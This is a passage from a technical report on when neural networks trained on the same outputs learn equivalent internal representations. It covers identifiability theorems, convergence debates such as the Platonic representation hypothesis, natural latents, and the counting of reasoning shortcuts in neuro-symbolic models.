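Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to these four models, because it assumes representations of equal width.

### What survives when diversity fails

Marconato and colleagues remove both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal width. They start from the fact that a softmax model may use only part of its representation. Let F be the span of the representation vectors, and G the span of the differences between label weights. We can call the projection of G onto F the used part of the representation. Moving f(x) in directions perpendicular to this subspace does not change any label probability.

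By the theorem, two models have equal output probabilities if and only if they are "extended-linearly equivalent". This means that the used parts of their representations have the same dimension, an invertible linear map relates the representations after each is projected onto its used part, and a matching linear map relates the label weights. The representations can differ in any way outside the used parts, including nonlinearly. If a model satisfies the diversity condition, its used part is the whole representation, so for models of equal width the theorem reduces to the earlier one.

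In the stop-or-go example, the used part is the first coordinate. It would still have only one dimension if the network were 2,048 dimensions wide, because the used part can't have more dimensions than there are weight differences, and this example has only one. Marconato and colleagues call the number of dimensions in the used part the model's effective complexity. All models with the same output probabilities have the same effective complexity, so it depends only on those probabilities.

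The linear properties in the paper's title include whether a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on a representation) can read off a given concept. In one of the paper's examples, a probe predicts from a text's representation how the model would answer if the question "Is the text written in English?" came next. If one model has a linear property within the used parts of its representation and label weights, so does every model with the same outputs. This isn't guaranteed outside the used parts. In the driving example, a linear probe can detect pedestrians perfectly from network A's representation, but no probe can detect them from network B's, because B represents a red light the same way whether or not a pedestrian is there.

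Parallel directions are another well-known property of language models. For example, the difference between the weights for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the used part of the label weights, such parallelism reflects the model's behaviour, because the log odds between "easy" and "easiest" are proportional to those between "lucky" and "luckiest" in every context. Outside the used part, models with equal outputs can differ in whether their directions are parallel.

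Yet researchers often see parallel directions when they plot the few dimensions in which representations vary most. Large distortions outside the used part would dominate such plots and hide the pattern, so real models seem to resemble each other more than equal outputs require. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the widths used in practice may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the architecture and training algorithm may favour certain solutions, but their theorem can't show which explanation is right.

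It also applies only approximately to real language models. The argument for separately trained models assumes that each fits the data distribution exactly. This may be impossible, because a softmax gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability, while some sequences never occur in real text. The outputs of the four GPT-2 versions also differ, since the larger ones predict text better.

### From agreement to the world

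None of this establishes that the shared representation matches any ground-truth factor. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that it does, up to a linear map, if the data arise in a particular way. Cross-entropy is the standard training loss for classifiers, and it is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The theorem makes these assumptions:

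- The d coordinates that describe an input's factors form a point z on the unit sphere.
- Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and its points cluster around that centre with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere, and a larger κ makes the cluster tighter.
- The classes are equally common, and the differences between their centres span all d dimensions, which takes at least d + 1 classes.
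- The mixing function is continuous and injective, meaning that it never turns two different points into the same input.
- The network's representation has d dimensions, and training reaches the lowest possible loss.

The proof follows from the one for two networks. By Bayes' rule, the true probability of class c is proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), which is also a softmax model, with z as its representation and κv_c as its label weights. A perfectly trained network gives the same probabilities, so this true model can take the place of the second network in the proof. Write h(z) for the network's representation of the input that z generates. Stacking the equations for d suitable classes gives L h(z) = κV z, where the rows of V are differences between class centres. V is invertible by assumption. Since z varies in all d dimensions, L is also invertible, so h(z) = κL⁻¹V z is a linear function of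 the true factors.

This result depends on the assumption about clusters. If we described the same inputs with other factors that are nonlinear functions of z, the network would still recover z up to a linear map, and those factors would be nonlinear functions of its representation. Training finds coordinates in which the log odds of the classes are linear, and the theorem assumes that these are the real factors. The theorem also leaves the linear map undetermined, so a single coordinate of the network's representation can still mix several factors.

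Reizinger and colleagues first tested the result on artificial data. The table gives the share of the true factors' variance explained by a linear function of the learned representation.

| Dimensions | Classes | Distribution within each class | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 97.2% |
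| 20 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 100 | von Mises–Fisher, κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| 5 | 100 | Normal | 99.6% |
| 5 | 100 | Laplace | 85.4% |

The normal and Laplace distributions violate the assumptions, but recovery was still nearly perfect with the normal distribution. The data with 20 dimensions satisfied the assumptions, so the drop there probably comes from limited data or imperfect training. The tightest clusters gave the worst result. One likely reason is that tight clusters hardly overlap, so almost every point clearly belongs to one class and the labels carry little information about where it lies within its cluster.

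The next test used DisLib, a collection of image data sets with known factors. The researchers trained networks only to classify the object in each image and then fitted linear readouts for the other factors. In a data set of simple 3D shapes, the readout from a convolutional network had a correlation of 0.99 with the object's size, compared with 0.21 for a readout from raw pixels. For the camera's elevation in pictures of cars, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.15.

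The theorem can't explain all of these improvements. The dSprites data set shows each of its three shapes at every position, so shape carries no information about position, and a classifier could label every shape correctly while discarding position. A linear readout from the convolutional network still recovered position with a correlation of 0.99, though raw pixels alone gave 0.92. The labels can't have forced the network to keep this information, so the architecture or the training procedure must be responsible.

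Reizinger and colleagues also ran a test on photographs, using two networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Linear readouts from these networks predicted most of the properties that human annotators had marked, such as differences in texture, shape or brightness, significantly better than chance. Some properties, such as brightness, were also readable from raw pixels or an untrained network. This is much weaker evidence than the near-perfect recovery on artificial data. One of the networks, a ResNet50, has a 2,048-dimensional representation, so its 999 weight differences leave at least 1,049 dimensions unconstrained. Its readouts were slightly more accurate than those of the other network, which has 768 dimensions and could satisfy the diversity condition.

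### How realistic are the assumptions?

The assumption that classes are equally common looks easy to relax. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that real classes rarely are, but unequal frequencies only add a constant to each log odds, which a bias term in the final layer can absorb. The assumption about the shape of the factor space is harder to relax. They point out that an object's orientation in three dimensions does not correspond to a point on the kind of sphere they assume.

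The theorem needs labels that are partly random, which is the most serious difficulty for outcome supervision. Under the assumed distribution, every point on the sphere has some chance of belonging to every class, and the exact probabilities determine where the point lies. If a rule fixes the label, as in the driving example, the probability of "stop" is always 0 or 1. The log odds are then infinite, so they can't be equated as the proof requires. The labels show which side of a boundary a scene is on, but not its distance or direction from the boundary.

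The theorem also assumes that the label shapes the factors, with a class chosen first and then a point near its centre. But when a person labels a photograph, the contents of the photograph usually determine the label. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, studied how few labels could be enough to identify the representation in this second case.

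### Getting by with fewer labels

In their model, the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and each input carries labels for several tasks. Each label is either a weighted sum of the factors plus noise, or a yes-or-no answer whose log odds are such a sum. Unlike ordinary training, their training objective also requires the coordinates of the representation to be statistically independent.

Suppose a driving network has two factors, z₁ for how close a pedestrian is and z₂ for how close a red light is. It learns two yes-or-no tasks, whether to brake and whether to sound the horn, with log odds of 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + z₂. These are the same mixtures that the two microphones recorded in the linear ICA example. A perfectly trained network with a two-dimensional representation must compute both mixtures, so its representation is an invertible linear mixture of the factors. Linear ICA then recovers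 the factors up to order and scale.

The same argument works for any number of factors if there are as many tasks as factors and no task is redundant. So two yes-or-no tasks can separate two factors that a single stop-or-go label could not. This guarantee is stronger than that of Reizinger and colleagues, which recovers the factors only up to a linear map, but it requires the factors to be independent. It also requires the log odds to be weighted sums of the factors, which excludes the "pedestrian or red light" rule.

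Ahuja and colleagues also proved a result for a single task, which by itself fixes only one weighted sum of the factors. This result needs much stronger assumptions. The weighted factors must all have the same distribution, and the log of that distribution's density must be a polynomial of high odd degree. The required degree grows at least in proportion to the number of factors. The learned coordinates must also be independent and share one distribution, and the network may use only a restricted class of smooth, invertible functions.

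The proof first shows that each learned coordinate has the same distribution as each weighted factor, because both sets consist of independent, identically distributed variables with the same sum. It then compares the densities at points far from zero, where the largest value dominates the polynomial. At these points, the largest learned coordinate must equal the largest weighted factor, then the second-largest coordinate must equal the second-largest factor, and so on. An engineer could hardly check whether the factors behind real images have such a distribution, so the theorem mainly shows that one task can be enough in principle.

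Enforcing independence during training is difficult, so the researchers instead trained a network normally and then applied linear ICA to its last layer. This method has the same guarantee when there are as many tasks as factors. They tested it on artificial data with 16, 24 or 50 factors, each 0 or 1, using between half as many tasks as factors and an equal number.

With numerical labels, the representation matched the true factors far better after ICA than before, even with half as many tasks as factors. With yes-or-no labels, the gains were smaller. They disappeared with 50 factors, and also with 24 factors and 12 tasks. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' failure to learn the best possible predictions. The representations predicted the labels about equally well before and after ICA.

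## Do models that behave almost alike have the same concepts?

Roeder and colleagues' theorem requires exactly equal label probabilities, which real training runs never produce. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two runs can have nearly equal outputs, by the usual measure of closeness, without having nearly equal representations, even after the best linear map.

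### Nearly equal outputs, unrelated representations

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If one model gives label y the probability p(y | x) and the other gives it p′(y | x), the divergence for input x is

KL = Σ p(y | x) · log (p(y | x) / p′(y | x))

and we average it over inputs. It is zero only if the models agree on every label. Ordinary training also minimises a KL divergence, because the cross-entropy loss exceeds its lowest possible value by exactly the divergence between the true label probabilities and the model's.

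KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so it hardly changes if one model gives a label a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion. But the linear theorem recovers representations from log odds, which this difference shifts by almost 7.

Nielsen and colleagues' construction uses this gap, as an example with four labels shows. Suppose a model has two-dimensional representations, and its label vectors, each of length ρ, point east for "automobile", north for "truck", west for "ship" and south for "horse". The model represents every image by a vector of length 1 that points the same way as its label's vector. A second model is identical except that the vectors for "ship" and "horse" are swapped, along with the representations of ship and horse images.

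For a picture of a truck, "truck" scores ρ in both models. In the original, "ship" scores 0 and "horse" scores −ρ, and the altered model swaps these two scores. The models therefore differ only in how they rank the wrong labels. As the label vectors get longer, both models give nearly all the probability to the right label and the KL divergence between them approaches zero, even though the difference in their log odds grows.

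| Length of label vectors | Probability of the right label in both models | KL divergence | Gap in the log odds of "ship" against "horse" for a truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.7% | 0.129 | 6 |
| 6 | 99.5% | 0.015 | 12 |
| 9 | 99.98% | 0.001 | 18 |

No linear map turns one representation into the other. Such a map would have to leave east and north unchanged, because the automobiles and trucks did not move, so it would leave every vector in the plane unchanged. But the ships moved from west to south. Both models satisfy the diversity condition, so a linear map would have to exist if their outputs were exactly equal.

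The proof covers any representation with at least two dimensions, provided there are more labels than dimensions. In the researchers' two-dimensional simulation, lengthening the label vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the representations, which would be 1 if they were linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

If each input has a single correct label, as it does when a rule determines the label, both models' losses approach zero as the label vectors get longer. Two training runs could therefore get arbitrarily close to zero loss and still have representations that no linear map relates.

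Something similar happens in practice, at least in small representations. Nielsen and colleagues trained ten networks with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Images of each class formed a cluster. In all ten runs, trucks were next to automobiles and cats were next to dogs, but airplanes were next to birds in only five. In one run the trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. These two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, yet the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

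However, the KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, so their outputs differed even though their scores were similar. They show that equally good models can differ internally, which is a weaker finding than the theorem. With only two dimensions, the clusters also have to form a ring in which each has just two neighbours, while practical classifiers have hundreds of dimensions.

### Distances that count unlikely labels

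Nielsen and colleagues obtained a guarantee by replacing the KL divergence with a distance that gives unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones. For each label, they measure how much the difference between the two models' rescaled log probabilities varies across inputs. They do the same across labels for each input, and the largest variation sets the distance. If the distance is at most ε and the two models' representations have M dimensions, their dissimilarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε.

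The simulated models with permuted labels can't pass this test, since their distance stayed near 1.32 at every vector length. But the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 runs was 1.55, so the bound gives no information about them.

Wider networks came closer to meeting the condition. The researchers trained networks with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units to classify points in a plane by their direction from the centre, using 20 random seeds for each width. Among networks with over 90% accuracy, wider ones had smaller distances between their outputs and more similar representations, and both measures varied less between pairs of networks. Roeder and colleagues had also found that representations were more similar in wider layers. Both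 results come from particular tasks, and neither study proves that width must have this effect.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, uses a simpler distance, the root mean square difference between the models' logits (the scores that go into the softmax) after shifting them to average zero for each input. In the example with four labels, this distance is √2 times ρ, so it grows while the KL divergence shrinks. If the distance is d, the mean canonical correlation is at least 1 − d²/(Mμ), where M is the number of directions the logits occupy and μ is their variance in the direction where they vary least. If a model barely uses one of its dimensions, μ is small and the guarantee is weak.

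If every label's probability is at least τ, the KL divergence does limit the logit distance d, but only weakly when τ is small. The bound on d² is 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. In a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

The difference matters for distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The 2026 study trained teachers on pictures of birds in 33 classes and on annotations of one attribute per picture, such as the colour of the crest. Students learned to match the teachers' class probabilities or logits. The study then tested whether a linear classifier could read the attribute from each network's ten-dimensional representation.

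| Network | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Random guessing would give about 3% on attributes, so a linear classifier could recover almost nothing about the birds' attributes from the student trained on KL divergence, even though that student was slightly better than its teacher at naming birds. Part of this failure may come from poor optimisation, because the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. Logit matching also needs a teacher that supplies logits, whereas an ordinary label identifies the right answer but sets no target for the scores of the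 wrong ones.

Reizinger and colleagues recovered the true factors almost perfectly on some artificial data using cross-entropy, although the theory might lead us to expect little agreement between networks trained with this loss. Nielsen and colleagues infer that something else, such as the early phase of training, may push networks towards similar representations.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

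Some researchers expect this agreement to grow as models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different architectures, training objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Their main measurement compares two models by the neighbours of each input. For each input, they find the k inputs with the nearest representations in each model, then compute the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. The score is the average over all inputs. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a broad set of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did.

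Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models about which items were neighbours. CLIP, a family of vision models trained with captions, agreed most with the language models, but its agreement fell after further training to classify images. The highest score was still only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, which later tests also used, that score means the lists share between one and two items out of ten on average. Chance alone would give about 0.1 shared items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

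Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best representation, and deep networks tend to favour simple solutions. The first cause fits the theorems about label diversity. It also limits the hypothesis, since they expect that a system built for one narrow purpose might rely on shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

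A mathematical argument supports the hypothesis in an idealised world. This world is a sequence of discrete events, and every picture or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. A model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With unlimited data, the dot product of its representations of observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

log (P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)))

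where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together. One-to-one observations preserve these probabilities, so a model that sees only pictures and a model that reads only sentences end up with the same dot products.

Dot products determine a set of vectors only up to a rotation or reflection, so even in this ideal world, a coordinate that represents pedestrians in one model could represent a mixture of pedestrians and red lights in the other. Real captions and photographs also do not correspond one to one. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph conveys a belief in free speech, a counterexample the paper itself gives. More detailed captions did make the representations of language and vision models more similar.

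### Is the convergence real?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons, unrelated to shared content, that similarity scores can rise. First, when a representation has many dimensions compared with the number of inputs, even random vectors appear related on measures that use all pairwise similarities at once. Second, researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so both effects can inflate their scores.

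To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues pair images with the wrong captions many times, recompute the whole statistic each time, and find the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If that level is 0.4 and the real score is 0.5, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For a standard global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour agreement, it stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that only these local relationships converge.

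Later papers dispute even this narrower conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about relations from agreement about distances, and reports that relations converge globally too, as measured by minimum spanning trees (the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs). But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the local evidence.

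Shi and colleagues also question the correction for depth. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, correcting the maximum over layers changed the trend with model size from rising (0.68) to falling (−0.85). They attribute the drop to the correction itself, because the chance level of a maximum depends on how many dimensions each model effectively uses. When they compared fixed layers, either middle or final, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

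Another 2026 study, by Koepke and colleagues, found that neighbour agreement falls sharply on larger sets of inputs. Shi and colleagues explain that this is at least partly an effect of scale. Among a thousand photographs, the ten nearest to a picture of a dog may be any other dogs, but among a million they must match it in much finer detail. In several of Shi and colleagues' comparisons, agreement stays nearly stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Models may therefore share mostly coarse structure.

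Researchers also disagree about what the models converge on, if they do. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about its endpoint. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity alone can't establish what a representation is about. For instance, two driving networks that both represented pedestrians and red lights as the same thing could agree perfectly about which inputs are neighbours. The similarity measures in this dispute all ignore rotations, so they cannot compare individual coordinates.

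### The same picture from different parts

Networks can also produce the same output from very differently organised parts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) demonstrates this with images from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small neural network generates each picture by turning the position of every pixel into a colour. Kumar and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, to train new networks to reproduce some of these pictures, including a skull, an apple and a butterfly.

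The Picbreeder networks and the networks trained with SGD produced matching outputs but had different internal features. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), neurons in the Picbreeder networks often represent coherent features, such as the parts of a face, and changing a single weight tends to alter the picture in a meaningful way. In the networks trained with SGD, the features look like disorganised patchworks, and changing a weight distorts the picture incoherently. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, in which pieces of one concept are scattered across the network and separate concepts interfere with one another.

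A rotation could make an orderly representation look like a patchwork. To check for this, the researchers re-expressed the skull network's features along the directions in which they varied most. The result was slightly less fractured but still far from the Picbreeder version. For the butterfly, they changed the weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on rotation of the coordinates. The difference between the networks remained clear.

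The linear theorem allows such differences because it covers only the last layer, and a colour provides far too few outputs to constrain a whole representation. Guarantees for middle layers need further assumptions about the architecture. The experiments show that two networks can match perfectly in output and still differ in a way that matters to anyone who wants to edit one feature at a time. They do not settle the convergence debate, because they compare SGD with evolution guided by people, not one SGD run with another. Networks trained with SGD might all fracture in similar ways and so resemble one another.

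### When two agents can translate

We can ask whether one model's internal variables are a function of another's, instead of comparing vectors. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same world. Both models give the same probabilities for two observable parts of it, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents, or unobserved variables. The paper's theorem states when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

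It rests on two conditions. A latent satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. It satisfies redundancy if either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out its value. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. For example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately natural for two well-separated regions of the gas. We can estimate the temperature precisely from either region, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the motion of the molecules in the other.

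If both agents' latents satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee exactly when her latent is natural. The proof has two directions:

1. **A natural latent is always translatable.** By redundancy, Alice's latent equals some function f₁(X₁) and also some function f₂(X₂). Fix the value of Bob's latent. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent as well. But they are the same variable, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore fixes the value of Alice's.
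2. **No other latent is guaranteed to be.** Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. He may equally well use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these requirements are the redundancy condition.

It follows that if both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

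The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1. The more common side in one batch is usually the more common side in the other, and on average the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side is more common in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side, compared with 1 bit if both sides were equally likely to be the more common one.

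To apply the theorem to the driving network, let X₁ be the dashcam image and X₂ the stop-or-go label. The label is a function of the image, so we can work it out from either X₁ or X₂, and knowing it leaves no uncertainty about X₂. The natural latent is therefore the label, "pedestrian or red light". The theorem guarantees that any agent whose latent mediates between images and labels can express this condition, but not that it can express a separate concept of a pedestrian, because we can't recover that concept from the label.

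Suppose instead that X₂ is a picture of the same scene from a second camera. Both pictures show whether there is a pedestrian and whether the light is red, but also the weather and the time of day. A natural latent would have to include all of these. The theorem identifies these variables only as a group, and only up to a reversible recoding, so one agent might store "pedestrian" and "red light" while the other stores "exactly one of the two" and "red light". Each agent can calculate the other's values, but their first variables mean different things.

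A natural latent may also not exist. An exact one requires a quantity that we can calculate from either part alone and that makes the two parts independent once we know it. If X₁ and X₂ are Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.5, only a constant can be calculated exactly from either variable alone, and a constant does not explain the correlation. Approximate natural latents are more common, but the proven error bound grows with the number of observables, so for 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the rolls as two groups of 500.

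The assumptions about the agents may also fail. Alice and Bob must divide the world into the same parts and make the same predictions about them, although the theorem allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy. Bob's latent must also explain the whole relationship between the parts. A classifier that only outputs labels doesn't need to model how two regions of an image are related, so its internal variables may not mediate between those regions.

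Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to represent natural latents anyway, though this is an intuition and not part of the theorem. They reason that a predictor with limited capacity should favour a natural latent because it is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts. Even where a translation exists, the agents have to discover which of their variables correspond.

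## How many wrong concepts can give the right answers?

The theorems so far describe which changes to a network's internal variables leave its outputs unchanged. We can count these changes exactly if each concept takes only a few values and a known rule turns concepts into labels. Neuro-symbolic models, such as the driving network, fit this description because they combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) derived the count for training data that cover every combination of concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) extended it to data that omit some combinations.

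### From true concepts to learned ones

Write g for the list of true concepts in a scene, such as "pedestrian: yes, red light: no", and c for the list that the concept extractor outputs. The inference layer, β, turns c into a label. The count relies on four assumptions:

- Each input shows its true concepts unambiguously.
- The rule gives exactly one label for every combination of concepts, and the model has the correct rule from the start.
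- The training labels contain no errors.
- The concept extractor is flexible enough to learn any function of the input.

A trained extractor then defines a remapping α from true concepts to learned ones, where α(g) is its output for inputs whose true concepts are g. The intended remapping changes nothing, so α(g) = g. The model predicts every training label correctly if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every true combination g in the training data. Any other remapping that meets this condition is a reasoning shortcut, so the number of shortcuts is the number of remappings that fit, minus one.

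Suppose training covers every combination and n of them lead to a certain label. The extractor can map each of these n combinations to any of the n without changing the label, which gives nⁿ possibilities. Multiplying the possibilities for each label gives the total number of remappings that fit. The total is one only if each label comes from a single combination. More examples can't reduce it, because we already assumed that training covers every combination.

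### The parity of two bits

The XOR ("exclusive or") of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Two bits have four combinations, so there are 4⁴ = 256 remappings. Two combinations give each label, so 2² × 2² = 16 remappings keep every label correct. One is the intended remapping, and the other 15 are shortcuts. The table shows the intended remapping and two of the shortcuts.

| True bits | Label | Intended | Both bits flipped | Combinations merged |
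|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 00 | 11 | 00 |
| 01 | 1 | 01 | 10 | 01 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 01 | 01 |
| 11 | 0 | 11 | 00 | 00 |

In the last column, the first learned bit is always 0 and the second equals the label, so the extractor has already computed the answer and the rule returns it unchanged.

An extractor that reads each bit separately allows far fewer remappings. It can keep each of the two bits, flip it, or replace it with a constant 0 or 1, which gives only 4 × 4 = 16 remappings. Replacing a bit with a constant loses information that the label depends on, and flipping only one bit changes every label. The only remaining shortcut is to flip both bits, which gets every bit wrong but leaves every label unchanged.

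Marconato and colleagues tested three-bit parity in 2023 with three neuro-symbolic methods. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all concept combinations that imply a label. The Semantic Loss penalises a network for predicting concepts that contradict the label under the rule, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. By the formula, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 remappings fit this task. With each method, they trained models until 30 were nearly perfect, and all of these had learned shortcuts. No models learned shortcuts when they had to read each bit separately. The count also rules out shortcuts if the same network reads every bit, because flipping all three bits would change the parity.

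### One way to go and seven ways to stop

In the driving example with two concepts, one combination means "go" and three mean "stop", so 1 × 3³ = 27 remappings give the right answers, and 26 of them are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps the two concepts, and another switches on "red light" when either concept is present.

A third concept makes the ambiguity much greater. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues add "green light", with a rule that permits "go" only if the light is green and there is no red light or pedestrian. One of the eight combinations now means "go" and seven mean "stop". The "go" combination must map to itself, but each of the other seven can map to any of the seven. So 7⁷ = 823,543 remappings give the right answers, about 5% of all 8⁸, and all but one are shortcuts.

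Only 7! = 5,040 of these remappings keep the eight combinations distinct, so someone who knew the remapping could reverse it. The rest merge at least two combinations. For example, the extractor could report "red light only" in every scene where the car must stop, and it would never report a pedestrian.

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) explains shortcuts as symmetries of the rule. Rearranging the "stop" combinations among themselves leaves every label unchanged, much as rotating two Gaussian sources leaves their distribution unchanged. This account covers only reversible remappings, so in the driving example it leaves out the 818,503 remappings that merge combinations.

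With k yes-or-no concepts, there are 2ᵏ to the power 2ᵏ possible remappings. Five concepts allow more than 10⁴⁸, far too many to check one by one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task has any shortcuts is coNP-complete and that counting them is #P-complete, so no known algorithm does either efficiently in every case. Checking only swaps of two values can miss shortcuts, because the paper constructs a task where no such swap preserves the labels but a longer cycle of values does.

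For moderately sized tasks, an engineer can estimate the number before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of test tasks with a tool that turns the condition on α into a logical formula and counts its solutions. The tool considers a narrower class of remappings than the formula given earlier in this report. For three-bit parity, it found 24 solutions when the training data covered all eight combinations of bits and 192 when the data contained a single example.

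For a label that is 1 only if all three bits are 1, full coverage left 6 solutions, one positive example left 48, and one negative example left 336. A positive label is more informative because it means every bit is 1, while a negative label fits any of the other seven combinations.

### Sums of digits

Labels with more possible values can leave less ambiguity. In MNIST addition, a standard test, a model receives two images of handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. Suppose the same network reads each image separately, and training contains only the examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten pairs of digit values add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so there are 10 × 6 = 60 ways to assign values to the four digits that fit both sums. In one shortcut, the network reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. The other six digits never appear in training, so the sums don't constrain how the network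 reads them.

Marconato and colleagues show that adding two examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, removes the ambiguity among the four digits. The network must read 5 correctly to get 5 + 5 = 10. Then 4 + 5 = 9 fixes 4, 5 + 3 = 8 fixes 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 fixes 2. Training on all pairs includes every digit added to itself, which fixes all ten digits and leaves one assignment. Pairing a digit with itself doesn't help with parity, because two zeros and two ones both give 0.

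This depends on the network reading each image separately. A single network that receives both images together can swap the digits, or replace any pair with another with the same sum. Applying the formula to all 100 pairs gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ remappings that fit. In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues tested nearly perfect models of this kind and found shortcuts in 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of those trained with the Semantic Loss, and all of the Logic Tensor Networks. They again found none when the images were read separately.

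### What a count of zero guarantees

So far, each true combination has mapped to a single combination, but an extractor can also spread its probability over several. When shown a pedestrian, it could give 50% to "pedestrian only" and 50% to "red light only". DeepProbLog would add these probabilities and predict "stop" with certainty. If two remappings give the right answers, so do infinitely many mixtures of them.

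Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) proved that if there are no definite shortcuts and the inference layer satisfies a condition called extremality, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the correct concepts. Under extremality, it is therefore enough to check that the number of definite shortcuts is zero. The condition requires that whenever the extractor divides its probability between any two concept combinations that imply different labels, the most likely label is less certain than it would be under the more decisive combination alone.

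DeepProbLog satisfies this condition because it assigns the correct label probability one only if every combination with positive probability implies that label. Picking any one of these combinations for each g therefore gives a definite remapping that also fits. If only the intended remapping fits, the extractor can't assign any probability to a wrong combination.

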